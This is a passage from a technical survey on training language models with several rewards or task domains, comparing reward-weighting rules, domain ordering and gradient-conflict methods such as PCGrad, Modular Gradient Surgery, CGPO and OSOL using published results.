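A reward is saturated when nearly every rollout earns it, and the remaining differences between rollouts may be mostly noise. *SAW* gives an example with four rollouts and two equally weighted rewards. The first reward is saturated. The model is only starting to learn the second, on which one rollout scores 0.04 and the others score 0. By chance, that rollout scores 0.03 below average on the first reward, and another scores 0.03 above. If the two rewards are simply added, the rollout that made progress on the second reward gets an advantage of 0, while the one that scored above average by chance gets 1.63. GDPO can amplify such noise further.

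It is hard to predict which goal will saturate first. In the maths runs of the previous section, the model learned the length limit long before correctness stopped rising. In the tool-calling run in *SAW*, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward had only begun to rise. Dynamic methods therefore measure progress during the run instead of following a schedule.

### Rules that use only the reward scores

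The cheapest rules work from scores that training has already computed.

**Stage-aware weighting**, the method in *SAW*, uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean:

CVₖ = σₖ / (μₖ + δ),  wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + … + CVₙ)

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the whole batch, and δ is a small constant. The weights multiply the raw rewards in GRPO and the normalized advantages in GDPO, where an extra factor of n keeps the total at its usual size. A reward that can be negative must first be shifted above zero. The size of the shift changes the weight, which is a problem for reward models because their scores have no natural zero.

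**Saturation-aware reweighting** measures how close the average reward is to its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, define

sₖ = (meanₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ),  w̃ₖ = wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ

The mean covers the whole batch, wₖ is the developer's weight, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. The new weights multiply the normalized advantages, so γ = 0 gives ordinary GDPO. The rule needs known limits for each reward. It also assumes that the model can reach the upper limit. If the model can never solve more than 60% of the problems, correctness looks unfinished for the rest of the run.

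**Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO)** gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a prompt's group. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use

w̃ₖ = wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

where σₖ is now the standard deviation within the group. These weights also multiply the normalized advantages. But normalizing has already divided each reward by σₖ, so the two steps cancel:

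Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ(rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / Σₖ wₖσₖ

DVAO has the same numerator as a plain weighted sum under GRPO and differs only in the denominator, so it ranks the rollouts in a group exactly as the plain sum does. It changes how strongly each prompt counts, and it weakens the update most when the rewards conflict. If every answer in a group is wrong and only length varies, DVAO gives the same advantages as GRPO, so the push towards short wrong answers remains.

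### An example over three training steps

Suppose the coding assistant has two rewards of 0 or 1, one for using the right format and one for passing the tests, and the developer weights them equally. The table shows the share of the weight that falls on the normalized advantage for format, with the rest falling on the one for the tests.

| | Step 20 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the right format | 50% | 90% | 98% |
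| Rollouts that pass the tests | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Format weight, fixed (GDPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Format weight, stage-aware | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Format weight, saturation-aware with γ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Format weight, DVAO, if each group has these success rates | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

At step 100, one prompt has 16 rollouts, of which 15 have the right format and 6 pass the tests. After normalization, the right format is worth 0.25 and the wrong one −3.75, while passing is worth 1.25 and failing −0.75. Here are the combined advantages of two of the programs, before any batch normalization:

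| Rule | Passes the tests, wrong format | Fails the tests, right format |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (GDPO) | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| DVAO | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Stage-aware | 0.73 | −0.65 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 1 | 1.09 | −0.72 |

The fixed rule discourages the working program more than the broken one. Both batch-level rules reverse this. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which such an advantage changes sign, which is about 0.32 for this program. Whether the reversal helps depends on what the format is for, since a correct answer in the wrong format may be useless if another program has to read it.

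The rules differ even more for goals the model rarely meets. For a reward that 1% of rollouts earn, the factor before rescaling is about 10 with the stage-aware rule, 0.99 with the saturation-aware rule at γ = 1, and 0.10 with DVAO. The stage-aware rule can also treat differences between prompts as a training signal. For example, if half the prompts always succeed and half always fail, rewards vary a lot across the batch but not within any group.

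### How these rules perform

*SAW* compared stage-aware weighting against a baseline of equal weights on tool calling, using rewards for correctness and format. The table shows accuracy on a function-calling benchmark, averaged over four evaluations.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO, stage-aware | GDPO | GDPO, stage-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
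| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains are small, at most about one percentage point, but the method added less than 3% to the time per step. On summarization, it raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same judge model gave both the training rewards and the test scores, so the higher scores are weaker evidence that the summaries improved.

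Jiang and colleagues compared DVAO with a plain sum of the rewards on five maths benchmarks, giving equal weight to correctness and to staying within a 4,000-token limit. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of answers within the limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for the plain sum. On the 8B model, accuracy was 47.5% with DVAO and 46.3% with the plain sum. The gain was larger in tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where DVAO raised accuracy from 51.0% to 56.7% and correct formatting from 60.5% to 76.7%.

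Their GDPO results are harder to interpret. The 4B model's score fell from 25.8% to 13.4% after GDPO training. Training with separate normalization but without GDPO's batch step gave 38.8%, even though that step only divides the whole batch by one number. The drop probably has more to do with the training set-up than with separate normalization.

Wang and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they ran the competing rules in one codebase. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward began to fall when a response reached 1,024 tokens and was zero at 2,048. The benchmark scores are averages over two or three training runs per trained method, and the rewards are averages over three.

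| Method | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| DVAO | 40.0 | 508 | 0.452 | 0.996 |
| Stage-aware | 47.4 | 855 | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 856 | 0.533 | 0.923 |

Training with either batch-level rule gave clearly higher accuracy than GDPO, but answers were about 75% longer. The two rules' benchmark scores differ by about as much as scores vary between runs, though their correctness rewards differ more clearly. DVAO did no better than GDPO here, perhaps because each prompt had only four rollouts. Jiang and colleagues used 16 and warn that estimates of the standard deviation may be noisy with four or fewer.

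Saturation-aware reweighting had a similar drawback on code, where the rewards were the share of tests passed and whether the program ran without errors. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its pass rate was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks and lower on the fourth. Its programs had errors more often than GDPO's on three benchmarks and equally often on the other.

Noisy rewards can distort the weights that all of these rules set. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the length reward set to zero for about 30% of responses, regardless of their length. This makes a goal the model has mastered look unfinished and its reward more variable. Compared with clean training, correctness fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, 5.9 with GDPO, 2.3 with the stage-aware rule and 2.1 with the saturation-aware rule at γ = 0.75. DVAO lost nearly all its gain from training. Each result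 comes from a single run. Corrupting the reward for 10% of responses made almost no difference to any method.

### Rules that compare gradients

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an objective fastest. Comparing the gradients of different objectives shows whether improving one objective helps or hinders the others, which reward scores alone can't show.

Lu and colleagues compute a separate gradient ∇Jᵢ for each objective and update the weights as follows:

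1. Multiply each gradient by the sum of all the gradients:

   Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K)

2. Increase the weights of objectives with a high Iᵢ:

   wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηIᵢ / μ)

3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Here η is the learning rate, and μ limits how far the weights move in one step. Iᵢ is large when objective i still has a strong gradient, or when improving it also helps the others. The rule is based on the approximation that a small training step raises the sum of all the objectives by about η(w₁I₁ + … + w_K I_K), so moving weight to objectives with a high Iᵢ increases that sum fastest. The sum counts every objective equally, regardless of the developer's preferences.

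The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on maths with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The clarity reward only checked for words that mark steps, such as "first" and "second", so it was easy to satisfy. REINFORCE and RLOO are policy-gradient algorithms that, unlike GRPO, don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Each table cell gives accuracy, response length in tokens, and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of a run.

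| Algorithm | Fixed equal weights | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0% / 861 / 96.0% | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 76.0% / 1,336 / 85.0% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |
| RLOO | 82.0% / 847 / 93.7% | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% |

The weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Even so, the responses were shorter than with any of the three fixed weightings tested. A fixed weighting that favoured conciseness and clarity was slightly more accurate with RLOO, at 83.0%. The gains were also limited on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost accuracy whenever their responses became shorter.

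This rule needs a separate gradient for each reward, which made each training step 159–189% slower in *SAW*'s tests with two rewards. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only 16 middle layers, and they effectively switched off GRPO's clipping to keep the gradients additive. The rule reached its best checkpoints about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, which doesn't make up for the slower steps. In tool calling, stage-aware weighting matched or beat it on overall accuracy with far less computation.

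Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA) avoids most of this cost. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, start from an older method that looks for the weights c that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimize ‖c₁∇L₁ + … + cₙ∇Lₙ‖², with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1

Lᵢ is the loss for objective i. If the shortest combination of gradients isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no small step can improve them all, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point. Finding this combination directly means comparing gradients with billions of entries. PAMA replaces each gradient with the advantage Aᵢ, a single number, and minimizes (c₁A₁ + … + cₙAₙ)².

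PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, so the combined advantage is simply the smallest one. If a response has advantages of 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.3 for concision, its combined advantage is 0.3. If it is below the baseline on either goal, its combined advantage is 0. Training therefore reinforces only responses that score above the baseline on every goal and never directly discourages bad ones.

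PAMA adds negligible computation, and He and Maghsudi trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single GPU. Over eight runs with GPT-2 on film reviews, PAMA got higher rewards for positive sentiment and length than a fixed weighted sum. Both goals are fairly easy and need not conflict. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for Qwen3-8B, it reached only 34–38% accuracy on maths, with responses of about 1,930 tokens against a limit of 2,048. The original code wasn't public, so the poor results may come from the reimplementation. But a method that never discourages bad responses could easily fail to shorten long ones.

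### Rewarding progress in hypervolume

Lu and colleagues propose another rule for developers who already have weights in mind. After each step, they test the model on validation problems and calculate ΔHV, the hypervolume that the new checkpoint adds to the best ones so far. They then multiply every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 as its contribution grows. All the rewards get the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change. The rule makes steps larger after progress and smaller otherwise, but it requires a validation test after every step.

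With standard GRPO, even this effect disappears, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor. The reported differences between GRPO with and without the rule are therefore probably due to chance. They range from 0.7 points lower accuracy to 1.8 points higher, and from 82 fewer tokens to 81 more. With REINFORCE, where the factor does matter, the rule improved all three measures for two of the three weightings. With the weighting that favoured accuracy, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, length fell from 837 to 827 tokens, and clarity rose from 97.7% to 98.8%. Most of the differences with REINFORCE are no larger than the apparent chance variation with GRPO.

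### Learning the weights with a second network

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a small network to choose weights for each prompt. The language model takes these weights as an input and writes responses, and reward models score them. Training keeps the best 70% and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The weight network then learns to choose weights that make the selected responses more likely, while staying close to a reference:

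w̃ₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σₗ exp(rₗ/τ)

The parameter τ controls how strongly the reference favours the highest score. The reference gives more weight to goals on which the response already scores well, whereas the saturation rules give those goals less. The reference describes the balance a response achieved, so that the model can learn to produce that balance on request.

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For two pairs of goals, their trade-off curves lie outside those of the baselines, which include averaging the parameters of separately trained models. In an ablation, taking the weights directly from the reward scores worked worse than choosing them at random. The method needs an additional 0.6B-parameter network during training. Users can set the weights themselves afterwards.

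### Whether the developer's priorities survive

A developer sets the weights according to how much each goal matters. Adaptive rules change them based on other quantities, such as how much a reward varies or how far it is from its maximum. The objection to these rules is that they override the developer's priorities.

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 0.9 to avoiding security holes and 0.1 to passing the tests, and the current success rates are 98% and 40%. With γ = 1, saturation-aware reweighting turns these weights into 0.018 and 0.06. Passing the tests now counts more than three times as much as security, although one program in 50 is still insecure.

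The formula also shows what the rule prefers. Leaving aside the normalization within groups, training with weights of wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ is the same as minimizing

Σₖ wₖ(1 − sₖ)^(γ+1) / (γ + 1)

With γ = 1, this is half the weighted sum of the squared shortfalls, so one large shortfall is worse than several small ones. Suppose one model has the right format 98% of the time and passes the tests 40% of the time, while for another the figures are 90% and 46%. With equal weights, the first has the higher weighted sum, 0.69 against 0.68. Under the adaptive rule, the second is better, because its squared shortfalls add up to 0.30 instead of 0.36. Some developers would agree with that choice, but it differs from the ranking given by the weights they set.

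Fixed weights don't reliably express priorities either. GRPO cancels them in groups where only one reward varies, and GDPO gives extra influence to rare outcomes. The objection is also weak if an adaptive rule produces a model that is better on every goal. With REINFORCE, the gradient-based rule outperformed all three fixed weightings on every goal. The saturation-aware rule produced a more accurate model than GDPO, but one that gave longer answers. Wang and colleagues don't report results for GDPO with a higher weight on correctness, which might have achieved the same balance of accuracy and length.

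| Method | What happens to the developer's weights |
|---|---|
| Hypervolume rule | It keeps them unchanged |
| DVAO | It keeps them for ranking the rollouts in each group, but changes how much each prompt counts |
| Saturation-aware reweighting | It multiplies them by a factor that shrinks as a goal improves, so they are no longer the target |
| Stage-aware weighting | It ignores them unless the developer multiplies them in, and even then they are not the target |
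| Gradient-based rule | It uses them only as starting values, if at all |
| PAMA | It has no place for them |
| Meta-Aligner | It chooses its own during training, but users can set them afterwards |

A developer can limit the risk by setting a minimum for each adjusted weight. In the security example, a rule that never cuts a weight below half its original value would leave security at 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the tests. For a requirement that every response must meet, a conditioned reward is safer because its purpose doesn't depend on how often the model already succeeds. Before adopting an adaptive rule, the developer should compare it with several fixed weightings, since a single equal-weight baseline can't show whether the rule improved the trade-off or only moved to a different point on the same one.

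## Mixing tasks that have different rewards

The weighting rules above mostly balance several rewards on the same response. When each domain has its own prompts and reward, developers also have to decide how many prompts to use from each domain, whether to mix the domains in every batch or train on them in turn, and what to do when an update that helps one domain harms another.

### What a share of the batch does

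*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective of a mixed run as

J = μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … + μ_M R_M

where R_m is the average reward on domain m, and μ_m is the probability that a training prompt comes from that domain. The shares act as the weights of a weighted sum, which is why adding maths prompts gives maths more influence.

Tasks sampled equally often can still affect training unequally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three small models with GRPO, drew each task with equal probability, and measured the length of each task's gradient. On a 7B Qwen model, the squared length was up to 15 times as large for code as for competition maths. In a run with three kinds of maths problems, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the harder problems. At that maximum, the arithmetic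 gradient was about 5.7 times as long (the square root of 33), as if arithmetic had a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

Tasks with long gradients did not necessarily improve quickly. Code, for example, was among the least improved of the four tasks in its mixture, and arithmetic had almost stopped improving by the middle of the run. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. On the maths mixture, the 7B model's accuracy dropped from 69.7% to 66.0%. Advantage size, success rate and response length did not explain the differences in gradient length between tasks, so a developer has to measure gradient lengths directly.

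Response length can still matter, depending on how the software averages the loss. Some implementations average over all the tokens in a batch. If half the responses are maths solutions of 4,000 tokens and half are chat replies of 400, maths supplies 91% of the tokens. Averaging within each response first gives the two domains equal weight, but each token in a maths solution then counts a tenth as much as one in a chat reply.

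In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much adjusting the task proportions alone could achieve. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths, rewarding correct answers, and on chat, using a reward model's score. Maths made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the prompts. Maths scores rose with the share of maths, while chat scores followed no simple pattern. Even with 90% maths, the model did worse on maths than one trained on maths alone.

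Cai and colleagues attribute this to interference, since the remaining chat prompts still change the parameters that maths depends on. With 64 prompts per batch, a 10% share is only about six chat prompts, so their gradient is also noisy. But the mixed runs also had a KL penalty, which the main maths runs did not, and this may have lowered their maths scores.

The half-and-half model averaged 58.9 on three maths benchmarks, compared with 61.3 for the model trained on maths alone. This gap is uncertain because more than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the mixed model gave five fewer correct answers out of 120.

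### Training one domain after another

A developer can also finish training on one domain before starting the next. Cai and colleagues tried training on maths first and on chat first. One of the chat benchmarks is scored from −100 to 100, so the average chat score can be negative.

| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Llama, maths | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
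| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | – | – |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Half and half | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |

When Qwen was trained on chat and then maths, it forgot some of what it had learned, and its chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0. Earlier training also limited what the model could learn later, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. When maths came first, the model's chat score reached only 38.3, which was 9.6 points below that of the model trained on chat alone. Rigidity was much weaker when chat came first, and the maths score ended 0.9 points below that of the maths-only model.

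They attribute the difference to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Maths training usually lowers entropy and chat training raises it. A model with low entropy produces similar rollouts, which gives GRPO fewer differences to learn from. Starting with chat therefore makes the model's rollouts more varied when maths training begins. Cai and colleagues recommend training first on domains that preserve entropy.

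That advice fits only one of the two models. On Llama, the chat score fell to −0.1 when maths came last, and the average over all benchmarks was 21.5, compared with 27.9 for the opposite order.

Some of these collapses may reflect answer format more than ability. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third stage on Qwen, the maths score was 59.9 if the first two stages were chat then maths, but 0.9 if they were maths then chat. The model that scored 0.9 still did well on general-knowledge and logic tests, so it probably gave its maths answers in a format the grader could not read. In preliminary runs, maths scores also dropped sharply during chat training unless the maths stage had rewarded a strict format.

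In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared orders across more domains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of maths, science and logic. The table shows percentage accuracy for separate models, the orders with the best and worst average scores, and a mixed run.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
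| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Training on the domains in a poor order lowered scores by 13 points on average. Much of the drop appeared with just two domains. Training on maths and then science gave 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. The 25.4% on science is about what guessing would give, since the test has four choices per question.

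Yang and colleagues found the best order by testing the alternatives, and it beat the mixed run only on maths. A developer who can't run such tests is safer with a mixed run, which doesn't require choosing an order. This agrees with the earlier finding in *To Mix or To Merge* that some mixtures cause little interference.

### When gradients conflict

In joint training, each domain in a batch produces its own gradient, and the optimizer adds them up. A small step changes an objective by roughly the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then makes the other gradient's objective worse.

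A model with only two parameters could have a gradient of g₁ = (1, 0) for maths and g₂ = (−2, 1) for chat. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Their plain sum is (−1, 1), which has a dot product of −1 with g₁ and 3 with g₂, so a step in that direction improves chat and harms maths.

An older method called PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

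g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (0.2, 1.4). Its dot product with g₁ is 0.2 and with g₂ is 1.0, so both objectives improve, although chat gains only a third as much as before.

With two objectives, this projection never harms either one, as long as the step is small. Each objective improves in proportion to ‖g‖²(1 − cos²θ), where g is its gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With three or more objectives, removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter before taking the step, which makes the guarantee only approximate.

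### Modular Gradient Surgery

Cai and colleagues found that the amount of conflict between maths and chat varies across the network. Suppose the dot product of the two tasks' gradients is +3 in an attention block and −2 in an MLP block (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately). The total is +1, so a method that uses only the total leaves the conflict in the MLP block uncorrected. If the dot products were +2 and −3, the total would be −1, and the method would project the gradients everywhere, even in the attention block, where they agree.

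Modular Gradient Surgery (MGS) treats each block separately:

1. Compute a gradient for each domain from its part of the batch.
2. Split each gradient into modules, such as the attention and MLP blocks of each layer.
3. For each domain, go through the other domains in random order. In every module where the dot product is negative, subtract the conflicting part.
4. Add the resulting gradients and update the model.

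The models were trained on maths and chat. The table gives their average scores on eleven benchmarks, which also covered instruction following, general knowledge and logic puzzles.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Better of the two sequential orders | 27.9 | 42.0 |
| Projection over the whole network | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 30.2 | 44.9 |

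MGS improved on plain mixing by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Nearly all of this came from projection, since projecting module by module added only 0.1 and 0.7 points. About two thirds of the gain on Qwen came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Maths scores rose slightly on Qwen and fell slightly on Llama.

When Cai and colleagues added instruction following to the training mixture, the gain was 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen. Projection over the whole network did worse than plain mixing on Qwen (43.0 vs. 44.6).

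The method adds little time, since the projections took about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours. But it has to store a gradient for every domain, which is practical only if the software spreads the gradients across GPUs.

### Damage without visible conflict

Projection can only correct conflicts that appear in the gradients. A domain can also lose accuracy when the gradients look unrelated.

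In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggested ordering domains by backward transfer, the effect that training on a later domain has on accuracy in earlier ones. They reported a 6.2% improvement over joint training. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used the *Omni-Thinker* order to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, maths, question answering and creative writing.

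| Test | Start | After code | After maths | After QA | After writing | After a short maths refresh | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.2 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| QA | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Writing | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Average | 54.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 65.6 |

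The maths score fell 8.8 points over the last two stages, mostly during QA training, and the four-stage run finished with a lower average score than joint training. Yet Ding and colleagues found that the maths and QA gradients in the joint run were almost at right angles, with a cosine near zero, which left little conflict for a global method to remove. Individual modules did show consistent conflict.

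Maths training and QA training mostly changed different neurons. Ding and colleagues trained on each domain in a separate run and identified the 10% of MLP neurons that changed most. For any two domains, the neurons that appeared in both sets made up less than 19% of the two sets combined. But the overlap was 51.5% between the neurons most active on maths prompts and those most active on QA prompts. QA training can therefore affect maths by changing neurons that the model uses for maths, even if maths training hardly changed them.

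Ding and colleagues describe the damage with a local approximation of the maths loss. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss changes by

Δ = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the maths loss at the end of maths training, and H is the average curvature of that loss along the move, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. Since g should be small at that point, the curvature term can dominate, and a small update can raise the maths loss a lot if it goes in a direction of high curvature. For example, if the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second.

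The simplest repair tested was to train briefly on maths again. This brought the maths score back up from 57.7 to 66.0 and barely affected the other domains. A similar refresh also worked on a model from the Phi family, where the original damage was smaller. For comparison, refreshing all four domains together gave 63.5 on maths.

They also tried to repair the model without further training by resetting selected neurons to their values from before the QA stage. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, that QA training had changed a lot, and that QA and maths training had pushed in opposite directions. Resetting 1.3% of the units recovered 20.4% of the maths accuracy lost to QA training, while resetting a random set of the same size slightly lowered maths accuracy. Resetting a larger set, which included attention units and made up 9.8% of the units, recovered 57.4% of the lost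 accuracy and lowered the QA score by 0.13 points.

These repairs are better evidence for the explanation than the curvature measurements are. At the end of maths training, the maths loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as much along the selected direction as along random ones, as the explanation predicts, but by the end of QA training the measured curvature had become negative. All the main results come from single runs, so the refreshed model's lead of 0.8 points over joint training could be chance. The recovery of 8.4 points on maths is much less likely to be.

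### Letting domains take turns within a batch

*Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CGPO, which is also based on curvature. It is unrelated to Meta's constrained method with the same initials.

Computing the full curvature of a language model would take far too much memory. Liang and colleagues instead split each batch by domain, update the model on one domain at a time in random order, and then scale the total change by a constant of 1.2. When domain i has already moved the parameters, domain j computes its gradient at the new position:

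g_j(θ + ηg_i) ≈ g_j(θ) + ηH_j g_i

where η is the learning rate. The extra term H_j g_i combines the curvature of one domain with the gradient of the other. Averaged over random orders, these terms move the parameters towards places where the two gradients have a larger dot product, which means less conflict.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on maths, code, science and writing, averaged 59.6 on seven benchmarks with CGPO and 56.6 with joint training. The gain was smaller on the 3B model, which averaged 50.4 with CGPO and 49.0 with joint training. On the 7B model, CGPO took 18.6 hours and joint training took 17.8. Liang and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' ordering method, which averaged 56.8 on the 7B model, almost the same as joint training.

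Curvature probably doesn't explain all of CGPO's gain. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) points out that the extra term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the direct effect of one domain's update on another shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the extra term should be tiny. A fixed domain order reached 58.5, so randomizing the order accounts for only about a third of the improvement.

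Step size is another possible reason. Liang and colleagues scale down each domain's gradient to keep the total step the same. An optimizer such as Adam would largely cancel that scaling, so four updates per batch could move the model further than one.

Other researchers have had less success with CGPO. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, it averaged 65.3, slightly below joint training at 65.6.

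### Updates that undo each other

Lin, Wang and colleagues argue in *One Step, One Lead* (2026) that comparing gradients at a single checkpoint misses how one update affects the next. In each of 32 trials, they updated Qwen3-4B once on maths and then once on chat, and measured how much the chat update lowered the probability of a separate set of maths responses.

They compared this damage with three possible warning signs. Conflict between the whole gradients had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the damage, and conflict within modules had one of −0.22. A useful warning sign would have a positive correlation. The third measure was backtracking, which occurs when one update makes a token less likely and the next makes it more likely again. For token i, let uᵢ be the change in log-probability from the maths update and dᵢ the change from the chat update:

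backtracking = average of (−uᵢ) × max(dᵢ, 0), counting only tokens with uᵢ < 0

A token that falls by 0.02 and then rises by 0.03 contributes 0.0006. Backtracking had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69).

This result weakens the case for gradient surgery, but less than it might seem. Each update used only two prompts. It also changed only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the parameters, so conflicts elsewhere in the network could not appear. Backtracking is also possible only after both updates, so it can explain damage but not prevent it.

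To act in advance, Lin and colleagues developed a method called OSOL, after the paper's title. It works as follows:

1. At each step, choose one domain as the focus and give it a larger weight than the others.
2. Compare the current model with the previous checkpoint on the focus domain's rollouts, and find the tokens that the last update made less likely.
3. Lower the advantages of these tokens slightly, with the largest reductions for the tokens that fell most. The corrections vary about 3% as much as the advantages themselves.
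4. Carry out the usual GRPO update on all the domains.

Lin and colleagues tested it on four domains: maths, code, instruction following and chat. These are average scores out of 100, with each domain counting equally.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 35.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.001 | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| MGS | 45.6 | 32.7 |
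| Curvature-guided CGPO | 45.3 | 35.3 |
| OSOL | 48.2 | 37.4 |

On the 30B model, OSOL scored 2.6 points (5.7%) higher than MGS. Most of the gain came from code, and instruction following ended below its level before training. On the 8B model, OSOL scored only 0.9% higher than GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, and MGS fell below plain GRPO because its code score dropped to 8.8. A small KL penalty is worth trying before any of these methods, since it takes only one setting and did nearly as well as OSOL on the 8B model.

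The weakest part of OSOL is its prediction of which tokens will rebound. Lin and colleagues measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a token that rebounds ranks above one that doesn't. OSOL scored 0.567 and a method based on estimated curvature scored 0.498, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the 5% of tokens that OSOL ranked highest, 66% rebounded, compared with 58% of all the tokens it considered.

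The ablations are hard to reconcile with such a weak signal. Without the token corrections, the 8B model still reached 36.0. With random corrections of the same kind, it fell to 18.4, lower than before training. If random corrections this small can ruin a run, the training may be unstable, and a 0.4-point difference between methods means little.

### Conflicts in preference data

Developers can also train directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model or rollouts. The usual method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, extend it to several objectives with a method called RACO. Each objective i has its own preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, and its own loss:

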